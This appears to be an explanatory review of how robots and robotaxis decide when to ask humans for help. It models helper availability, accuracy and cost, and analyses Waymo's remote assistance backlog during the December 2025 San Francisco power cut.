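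Distance matters because much of the help has to happen in a particular place. An oracle can tell a robot which way to turn from anywhere, but a person has to walk to the lift to press its button. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2021) therefore surveyed potential helpers about how far they would go, whether a robot might interrupt them and how often they would help. The robot can wait by the lift until somebody passes, which takes time, or go to an office and interrupt somebody's work to bring them to the lift.

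For a robot that waits, availability isn't a fixed number. Suppose that a willing person passes the lift every eight minutes on average, at random times. The probability that help arrives within t minutes is

α(t) = 1 − exp(−t/8)

This gives 22% after two minutes, 71% after ten and 98% after half an hour. Two robots in the same corridor could therefore report very different values of α simply because one waits longer before giving up.

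Waiting also takes up the time of whoever ordered the delivery, which λ leaves out because it covers only the helper's time. Let w be the penalty for each minute the robot stands there. If willing people pass every m minutes on average, a robot that is prepared to wait t minutes waits mα(t) minutes on average, and its gain from asking becomes

α(t) × (η − p − λ − wm)

If willing people rarely pass, the gain can now be negative even when their answers are always right. Suppose a robot would be right 62% of the time alone, the helper is always right, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.02. Waiting is worthwhile if willing people pass more often than every 14 minutes on average. Otherwise the robot should act on its own judgement at once. If the task can't go ahead until someone presses the button, p is zero and the limit rises to 45 minutes. These numbers are invented, and people in a real office don't pass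 at random, since a lift lobby that is busy at noon may be empty by six.

### What a robotaxi asks

A company can pay people to answer instead of depending on passers-by, as Waymo does with its remote assistance staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles and asked how their remote staff work.

One of the seven, Aurora (2026), runs driverless trucks. It replied that its remote specialists only give information or advice, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck should be no less safe and would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

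According to Waymo's reply to the senator, some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger is still in the car or whether the seats are clean. Others are harder, such as how to get around an obstacle, in which case an agent can suggest a path. The car may ask as an extra check even when it could go ahead with confidence. It sends each question only to an agent certified for that type of request. The agents do not watch particular cars, and after each answer they return to a pool and take the next question from any car.

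While a question is open, the car stays in control of its driving and keeps making its own decisions. According to the letter, it resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent has answered. Most robots in the earlier sections stop until the reply comes, so their success depends on α for every question. A Waymo car usually needs the answer only if it fails to find one itself. When an agent does answer, the reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

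Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post published on the same day as the letter, reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles and roughly 34 rides per agent per hour, so agents could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride, including everything they do between questions. Both ratios are rough, because some of the 3,000 cars will have been charging or parked, and some of the 70 agents belong to a team that also handles collisions and talks to the police. They may also be out of date. Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. By then Waymo had also paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, after California barred them.

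Markey also asked about delay, and the companies mostly answered with how long a signal takes to travel. Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its US centres and 250 for its centres in the Philippines. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that average delays in the replies ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies, and that May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No such threshold exists for remote assistance, and half a second matters less when a person needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply. A question can also wait minutes for a free agent, depending on how many agents there are and how often the cars ask. None of the seven companies told Markey how often their vehicles ask for help.

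### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major streets. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution the company had introduced in its early deployment. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

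Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides:

- At noon, the first traffic lights failed. For some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 pm, the company began to call some cars back to their depots, because its own buildings had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed down.
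- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up the effort to park the cars or bring them in.

For these requests, the cars waited until an agent replied instead of driving on while they looked for an answer themselves. This caution makes sense for a single car, because a wrong guess at a dark crossing could cause a collision. But it also leaves a car without an answer stopped in the road.

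Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to collect it. Waymo objects that many of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, no more than about 23% of the crossings would have involved a long stop.

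The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing on the event gives a higher number, over 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026). That can't be right, because only 829 vehicles were in the area. The figure is probably the number of stops, about two per vehicle. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026), a report on the same hearing, uses it that way.

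Even with the lower count, the stalled cars caused harm. According to the SFCTA's summary, at least three got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency workers use to reach the company.

Because the remote agents were overloaded, people nearby became the helpers, and emergency workers moved at least two of the cars themselves. City officials told the hearing that this wasn't the emergency workers' job, and Waymo's representatives agreed. The office workers who helped CoBot benefited from its deliveries, but a firefighter who moves an empty car gets nothing in return. The firefighter's time may also be worth far more than the ride, so a fixed λ can't represent both cases.

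Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the event showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

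### Eight hundred cars and twenty agents

A service that answers within seconds can end up with waits of many minutes. For example, suppose 800 cars, close to the 829 in Waymo's filing, are driving in the blackout area, and 20 agents are free to answer them, or one for every 40 cars. If each answer takes half a minute, the agents can answer 40 questions a minute. The number of free agents and the time per answer are assumptions, because Waymo has not published either for that evening.

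If each car asks once every 40 minutes of driving on an ordinary day, the agents get about 20 questions a minute and are busy half the time. If the questions come at random moments, fewer than one in 200 has to wait for a free agent.

Now the lights fail, and each car asks once in every 10 minutes of driving. If the cars all kept moving, they would send 80 questions a minute, twice what the agents can handle. The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting for an answer isn't asking anything else. It grows until enough cars are standing still to bring the number of new questions down to 40 a minute. At that point the average wait is

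wait = N/m − d − s

Here N is the number of cars, m is the number of answers the agents can give per minute, d is the driving time between one answer and the next question, and s is the time an answer takes. If the result is negative, the agents are keeping up and the wait is short. In the blackout, the wait is 800/40 − 10 − 0.5, or 9.5 minutes.

| Driving time between questions | Average wait for an agent | Share of cars standing still |
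|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Almost none | 1% |
| 15 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 75% |

The wait stays close to zero until the cars ask more often than about every 20 minutes. Beyond that point, each minute cut from the time between questions adds a minute to the wait. A threshold like this could partly explain why the cars had little trouble from noon until 5 pm but a serious backlog within the next hour. The city also got darker and its streets busier over the same period, so the calculation can't show that the threshold caused the backlog.

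One agent can normally serve 40 cars only because the cars rarely need help at the same time. A research robot that asks an oracle never competes with other robots for an answer. When cars share a staff of agents, a question from one car lengthens the wait for the rest, so the true penalty for asking rises when many cars ask at once. A fixed λ learned on quiet days would be too low that evening.

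In this example, the company could bring the average wait back under a minute by doubling the number of agents, taking half the cars off the road or getting each car to ask half as often. Extra agents would sit idle on most other days. Suspending the service, as Waymo did at 5:55 pm, reduces the number of cars, but cars stuck behind others can't leave quickly. Waymo's lasting changes mostly reduce the number of questions the cars ask. The company told the regulator that it can now mark a region as having a blackout, and that this added context leads the cars to send fewer requests about dead signals. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests, which should let staff act sooner than they did in December.

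Real queues of cars are harder to clear than this one. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If the car in front is still waiting, answering the car behind it achieves nothing, so agents who took questions in order of arrival might spend much of their time on cars that couldn't move. The commentary suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

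At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would have more capacity to respond. The company had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier, but they do not show how many agents could answer questions from San Francisco on the night of the power cut.

### When the connection fails

More agents would not help a car that can't reach them. The same power cut knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo's filing attributes the slow replies to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections, so the outage mainly tested the staff, and only partly, if at all, what the cars do when they can't reach an agent.

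Waymo told Markey that a car without a connection can keep driving safely until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Other companies described similar designs. Markey's office objected in its report that this assumes the car can get off the road without the guidance it has just lost. The objection is strongest in the conditions of that Saturday, when a car might be at a dark crossing in heavy traffic with no free kerb. Like a robot searching a kitchen without the teacher, the car has to pull over without help, and a company can find out how well it does this only by testing it with the helpers switched off.

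## Can a robot plan around helpers who are busy or unreliable?

A robot can plan for a helper's absences and mistakes the same way it plans for a blurred camera image. The oracular POMDP of 2007 had a single helper who was always available and always right. Rosenthal and colleagues replaced that helper with the people who work in the building, and called the result a Human Observation Provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP.

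### People at fixed places

Each person in a HOP-POMDP has a place, usually an office, and can help only when the robot is there. A person can tell the robot where it is but not which way to go. Each has an availability α, an accuracy η and a cost of asking λ, which the planner knows in advance. When the robot asks the person at place s, one of three things happens:

- a correct answer, with probability αη;
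- a wrong answer, with probability α(1 − η);
- silence, with probability 1 − α.

The robot treats silence as an observation, so it updates its belief about its position even when nobody answers. Asking does not move the robot, and it incurs a penalty of λ only if someone answers.

The robot is often unsure whose door it has reached, so it doesn't know which α and η apply. The planner has to account for everyone the robot might be talking to.

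Rosenthal and colleagues assume that asking the same person twice gives the robot nothing new, but their equations alone don't express this, because a POMDP draws a fresh observation every time the robot repeats an action. With no penalty for an unanswered question, a planner that followed the equations literally would have the robot knock at one door until somebody answered. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore added a rule that applies when the robot carries out its plan. If the plan is to ask and the person isn't available, the robot takes the best action other than asking.

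### Two routes worked by hand

The test problem has five states. The robot starts at state 1 and has two actions, B and C. Action B takes it to office 2 with probability 0.75 and to office 3 with probability 0.25, and action C reverses these probabilities. The robot can't tell which office it has reached. From office 2, action C earns a reward of 10 and action B loses 10. From office 3, these rewards are reversed. An answer from either office reduces the reward by 1.

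Without help, the robot assumes it reached the more likely office. It is right 75% of the time, so either route is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. With perfect helpers, it always learns where it is, so either route is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

Now suppose that both people are always accurate, but the one in office 2 answers 70% of the time and the one in office 3 answers 40% of the time. If the robot heads for office 2, it gets an answer with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625. If it hears nothing, it is at office 2 with probability 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 or at office 3 with probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and it bets on office 2. The two routes are then worth

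towards office 2: 0.625 × 9 + (0.225 − 0.150) × 10 = 6.375

towards office 3: 0.475 × 9 + (0.450 − 0.075) × 10 = 8.025

The robot does better heading for the person who answers less often, because it fails only if it ends up at the office it didn't expect and nobody there corrects it. When it heads for office 3, it fails if it ends up at office 2 by accident and the more available occupant there doesn't answer, which happens in 7.5% of runs. When it heads for office 2, the same kind of failure happens in 15% of runs.

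Silence also changes the robot's estimate of where it is. If it heads for office 3 and hears nothing, its confidence that it is there rises from 75% to 86%, because the person in office 2 would probably have answered. If it heads for office 2 and hears nothing, its confidence that it is there falls from 75% to 60%. If both people answered 55% of the time, silence would not change the estimate, and both routes would be worth 7.2.

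Little of the difference between the routes comes from unanswered requests having no cost. If an unanswered request also cost 1, the routes would be worth 6.0 and 7.5, and their ranking would not change. The helpers' accuracy matters much more. If both people were right only half the time and every wrong answer named the other office, asking would be worth at most about 4.5, so the robot should not ask.

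Rosenthal and colleagues also planned a route through part of a real building, using 37 offices and availabilities from their survey of its occupants. Their planner chose a longer path than the shortest one because it passed more people who were likely to be in. They conclude that this should make more trips succeed, but they report only the planned route, not a count of trips.

### Learning who answers

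A robot in a new building doesn't know anybody's α or η. Rosenthal and colleagues' learning algorithm, LM-HOP, estimates them while the robot works. The robot mixes the actions in its current plan with random ones, so that it sometimes asks people the plan would ignore. After each request, it adjusts its estimate of every person's availability in proportion to b, the probability that it was at that person's place:

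after silence: α ← (1 − b/t) α

after an answer: α ← (1 − b/t) α + b/t

Later requests count for less because t grows with experience. Suppose t is 10, both estimates are 0.6 and the robot is 75% sure it is at office 2. If nobody answers, the estimate for office 2 falls to 0.555 and the one for office 3 to 0.585. A similar update raises the accuracy estimate for the place the answer named and lowers it for the others.

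The robot makes a new plan only when a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that an estimate has moved away from the value in the current plan. It needed 20 to 30 new plans to learn the helpers' availability alone, and about ten more to learn their accuracy too. Earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million on problems of similar size, and they also needed an oracle to tell the robot its true state.

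In a test with accurate helpers, the robot initially assumed that nobody would ever answer. Over 5,000 runs, it estimated availabilities of 0.67 and 0.41, against true values of 0.70 and 0.40. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that the algorithm may not reach the true values. If one person always answers and another never does, a robot unsure of its position will still attribute some of the silence to the person who always answers.

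Learning also reduced the reward. LM-HOP earned 3.021 per run on average, compared with 4.742 for a version that always followed its current plan without exploring and 5.577 for a planner that had the true values. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP for its consistency, because the version that never explored did very badly whenever it happened to choose the worse path first, and well otherwise.

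### A rule for one decision

A designer who doesn't want to solve a POMDP can still use the same quantities for a single choice. By the first section's formula, asking gains α(η − λ − p) over acting alone, where p is the robot's chance of being right on its own. If waiting for a reply also costs W on average, whether or not one comes, the robot should ask when

α(η − λ − p) > W

With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the rule separates helpers that look alike in an experiment with an oracle:

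| Helper | α | η | α(η − λ − p) | Ask if waiting is free? | Ask if W = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate, often away | 0.4 | 1 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| Usually right, often there | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.035 | Yes | No |
| Always there, less accurate | 1 | 0.85 | −0.05 | No | No |

The last helper is right more often than the robot, and asking still loses, because five extra successes in 100 don't pay for the helper's time. Dividing by α shows how accurate a helper must be:

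η > p + λ + W/α

Once waiting costs something, a rarely available helper has to be more accurate to be worth asking.

The rule needs the helper's accuracy on the specific question being asked, which can vary from one question to another as widely as it did between Cai and Mostofi's images. It also treats silence as uninformative, which is right only if the chance of an answer doesn't depend on the fact the robot is asking about. In the five-state example, the rule would give both routes the same value if the two people were equally available, and would miss the gap of 1.65 that appeared when they weren't.

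### Helpful people and busy moments

A single α per person also doesn't show why someone failed to respond. A colleague who ignores the robot may dislike helping robots or may be late for a meeting, and the robot should draw different conclusions from each. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) separates these causes.

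The researchers built an online office in which each participant played an IT administrator who went from room to room maintaining computers. A mail robot sometimes asked the participant to lead it to a room. The researchers varied how busy people were, from having free time to having barely enough time to reach the next task, and how often the robot asked for help when it met them. The 140 participants received 1,260 requests. They led the robot to the right room in response to 29.3% of the requests, clicked "can't help" for 21.3% and ignored 45.3%. For the remaining 4.1%, they helped wrongly or by mistake.

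If a refusal counts as no answer, these people had an availability of about 0.33 and an accuracy of about 0.88. They fell short of an oracle mostly because many didn't help at all, while few gave the robot wrong answers.

The fitted model gives the probability that a person helps as

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), with f = u − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here u is the person's helpfulness, which averages zero and which the robot can't observe. Busyness b is the time a task needs divided by the time available, so it is 0 in free time. The frequency ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked. Because ρ appears only multiplied by b, frequent requests make a busy person less willing to help but have no effect on someone with free time.

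The table shows the formula's results for a robot that asked for help in one of its last five encounters. Less helpful and more helpful people are one standard deviation below and above the average, respectively.

| Person | Free time | Just enough time to help | Barely enough time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less helpful | 8% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Average | 49% | 24% | 7% |
| More helpful | 92% | 78% | 46% |

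A helpful person in a rush is about as likely to help as an average person with nothing to do. A robot that considered only busyness would overlook the helpful person, and one that considered only past behaviour would interrupt people at bad moments.

Nanavati and colleagues gave the model to a planner. When the robot meets someone, it either asks for help or walks past and picks one of 31 rooms at random. It gains 1 point for a correct room and loses 0.2 for every request, even if the person ignores it. In a single encounter, asking is the better choice when the person would help with a probability above about 21%, so the robot should ask an average person who has just enough time to help but not one in a rush. It may also ask to learn what someone is like.

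The planner learns about u from each encounter. Suppose a new person is equally likely to be any of the three types in the table. If they refuse when they have free time, the chance that they are the helpful type falls from 33% to 6%, but if they refuse when they are in a rush, it falls only to 22%. Nanavati and colleagues slowed this learning because their model mispredicted 22% of people's responses, and a robot that relied on it fully would give up on people too soon.

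In a second study, 100 people each met two robots, one with the full model and one with a simpler model that left out either the person or the context. Each participant encountered each robot 20 times.

| Robot's model | Requests | Helped | Not helped | Correct rooms | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and context | 7.76 | 3.83 | 3.93 | 4.29 | 2.74 |
| Context only | 9.64 | 3.26 | 6.38 | 3.80 | 1.87 |
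| Person only | 10.40 | 3.48 | 6.92 | 3.88 | 1.80 |

The robot with the full model got help with 49% of its requests, while the other two robots got help with about a third. The differences were statistically significant for reward but not for correct rooms, so the clearest benefit was fewer wasted interruptions. The model that considered only the person resembles a HOP-POMDP with a better way of learning.

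This study is also evidence against assuming that unanswered requests have no consequences. Every request raises ρ, even if the person doesn't respond, and a higher ρ makes busy people less willing to help later. The study took place online with one person in the office, and the program gave the robot that person's exact level of busyness. A physical robot would have to guess it from signs such as walking speed or a calendar.

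### The workload of a person at dinner

The penalty for asking, λ, also changes from moment to moment. This matters most when the same person has to answer all the questions, as with a robot that feeds someone who can't eat without help. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) modelled that person's workload in *To Ask or Not To Ask*. They are a different team from the Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova who tested misleading suggestions.

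In one study, a robot arm picks up bite-sized food with a fork, using one of six combinations of angle and rotation, and can ask the diner which one to use. The researchers treat each bite as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the robot sees a situation, chooses one action and learns only how that action turned out.

To model workload, the researchers ran an online study in which a simulated robot interrupted people every one or two minutes. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 other people. Some questions were multiple choice, while others asked people to draw a box around a food or explain in words why the robot had failed. In some conditions, participants were also adding numbers or transcribing a video. After each question they rated their workload, which the researchers converted to a score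 from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.40 for people with limitations and therapists, and 0.36 for the rest. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was almost 0.3.

From these ratings, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a person's workload from their initial workload and the questions they have already answered. The robot asks when

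G > w × predicted workload

G is the optimistic estimate of the success rate for the second-best way to pick up the food minus the pessimistic estimate for the best, and w is a scaling factor. If the robot estimates a success rate of 0.7 ± 0.1 for its best option and 0.6 ± 0.2 for its second-best, then G is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With more experience of the food, the margins might shrink to 0.03 and 0.05, which would make G slightly negative, and the robot would stop asking for help no matter how rested the diner was.

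The rule was tested with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis. Each plate held banana, carrot and cantaloupe, and the robot had up to three attempts at each piece.

| Robot | Successful share of attempts | Pieces picked up, of 3 | Questions per plate | Rise in workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Asks selectively | 0.68 | 2.53 | 1.74 | 0.21 |
| Always asks | 0.87 | 2.68 | 3 | 0.39 |

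The selective robot mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork. It gained about 0.3 more pieces per question than the robot that never asked. Asking about everything added only 0.12 pieces per extra question and nearly doubled the rise in workload.

A workload model can also make a robot ask too rarely to feed people well. In simulation, the robot asked for help with about 87% of foods when its model came from people without limitations, and about 33% when it came from people with limitations and the therapists. The share of attempts that succeeded was 0.67 with the first model and 0.34 with the second, barely above the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. The diner with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with every robot, which the researchers suggest may be because the diner often asks for assistance in daily life. One person's reports can't disprove the model,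 but a group average is only a rough guide to an individual.

The diner is still an oracle in most respects. The researchers assume that the diner always answers and always chooses the best way to pick up the food, so α and η are both 1 and only λ is realistic. Nanavati and colleagues did roughly the opposite. They modelled who helps and when, but kept the penalty for each request fixed.

### Helpers who can be persuaded

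Rosenthal and colleagues' assumption about repeated questions suits questions of fact, but a person's willingness to help can change. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the robot negotiates with its helper over who should do each step of a household task.

A language model reads the conversation so far and estimates P, the probability that the person will agree to a step. The planner then compares the robot's expected time for the step with

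v × (person's time) / P

where v says how much more the person's time is worth than the robot's. If v is 3 and the step takes a person 10 seconds, the cost is 60 seconds at P = 0.5 and 120 seconds at P = 0.25. A robot that expects to need 80 seconds would ask in the first case and try the step itself in the second. Dividing by P is the right calculation if every request has a fresh chance of success, which is the opposite of Rosenthal and colleagues' assumption.

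In one exchange, a participant told the robot to open a package with scissors. The robot explained that it couldn't but offered to bring the scissors, and the participant agreed to do the cutting. Over such conversations, acceptance of the robot's requests rose from 55% to 86%.

Eighteen people each worked with this robot and with one that a language model controlled directly. The teams completed 14 of 18 tasks with the first robot and 5 of 18 with the second. The estimate of P can't explain a gap this large. The second robot had no reliable information about its own abilities and often took on steps it couldn't do. People did 40% of the steps with the first robot but only 18% with the second. Yu and colleagues allow for helpers who refuse a step, but they assume that anyone who agrees to one can do it.

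### Advisers whose reliability changes

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, took on the accuracy of advice instead. Their agent can pay to ask an adviser which action to take, and it treats the adviser's reliability as something hidden that it must infer. If Q(a) is the value of action a, the adviser suggests it with a probability proportional to

exp(β Q(a))

When β = 0 the advice is random, and when β is high the adviser nearly always names the best action. For three actions worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with β = 1 suggests them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an agent is certain of the actions' values, assigns equal probability to β = 0 and β = 1, and then receives the worst action as advice, its probability that the adviser is guessing rises from 50% to 79%.

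The agent practised on a simulated chase after a moving target. With a random adviser, it asked 0.33 times per chase, while an agent that wrongly assumed a good adviser (β = 5) asked 21.57 times. The two did equally well with a good adviser. Learning was less useful with a mediocre adviser (β = 1), as the agent asked more than five times per chase and scored −11.01, slightly worse than the −10.77 of an agent that never asked.

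Another version of the agent assumed that the adviser's reliability could change at any step, as it might if a person got tired. This version recovered faster when the advice got worse. But when the adviser was always random, it kept checking whether the advice had improved, asking 5.75 times per chase. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest linking changes in reliability to identifiable events, such as a new operator, so that the agent checks again only when there is a reason.

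### Does each person need to supply data?

An oracle model needs no data about individual people, but these models use numbers that differ from person to person. A delivery robot may meet a visitor only once, and few people would want to fill in a questionnaire before a robot can ask them for directions. According to this research, robots can learn about people during use, but how well that works depends on what they have to learn.

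A robot can learn fairly easily how willing people are to help, because it finds out at once whether somebody helped and can start from what other people did. Nanavati and colleagues' robot began with a distribution fitted to 140 strangers and adapted to a new person within 20 encounters. LM-HOP started with no prior data and needed 1,000 to 2,000 runs, or 100 to 200 days at ten deliveries a day. By then, some occupants would have changed offices.

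Estimating a helper's accuracy takes much longer. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, a robot needs to know whether a helper is right more than 90% of the time. After 20 answers, an estimate of 85% has a standard error of about eight points, so the helper's true accuracy could easily be above or below 90%. Reducing the error to two points would take about 320 answers. The robot must also find out which answers were right, which isn't always possible.

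A robot that starts out too pessimistic about its helpers can fail to learn how useful they are, because it never asks them. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's second simulated task, in which the agent collects rock samples, each request carried the same penalty as a sensor reading. The agent that was supposed to learn its adviser's reliability never asked for advice, even when the adviser was excellent. The version of LM-HOP that always followed its plan had a similar problem. It started with an availability estimate of zero, so it expected no benefit from asking and learned very slowly. Random exploration fixes this but causes some pointless interruptions. Starting with a higher estimate, based on other people's data, should cause fewer.

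Jiang and colleagues did without individual data, training one help-request policy for everyone on records of 134 simulated tunnel missions. The network learned to predict how far the robot would get alone and how much an intervention would help. In training, an unanswered alert still earned a reward if the robot stayed stuck, since the alert had been justified, and a penalty if the robot got moving by itself.

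Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while busy checking its object detections. They received 17.0 alerts per session with fixed alerts, which went off when the robot stopped or explored nothing new, and 10.7 with the learned policy. The robot explored 678 square metres with the learned policy, up from 596 with fixed alerts. The share of alerts that led to a useful intervention rose from 47% to 63%, and participants rated their workload lower. The policy did not learn from participants during the sessions, but Jiang and colleagues plan to add this. They also note that the simulated users in their earlier tests answered every alert immediately.

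A single policy for everyone suits short encounters with strangers, as in this study, where most participants were novices. A robot that works with the same few people for months has more to gain from learning how helpful each one is, but it can also do them more harm, because the more accurately it learns this, the more often it will ask the helpful ones. Nanavati and colleagues point out that women tend to be, or are expected to be, more altruistic, so such a robot could give them more of the work. They suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly. Their model predicts that busy people will help less if the robot asks too often, but it predicts no such effect for a helpful person with free time, who could therefore get a request at every encounter.
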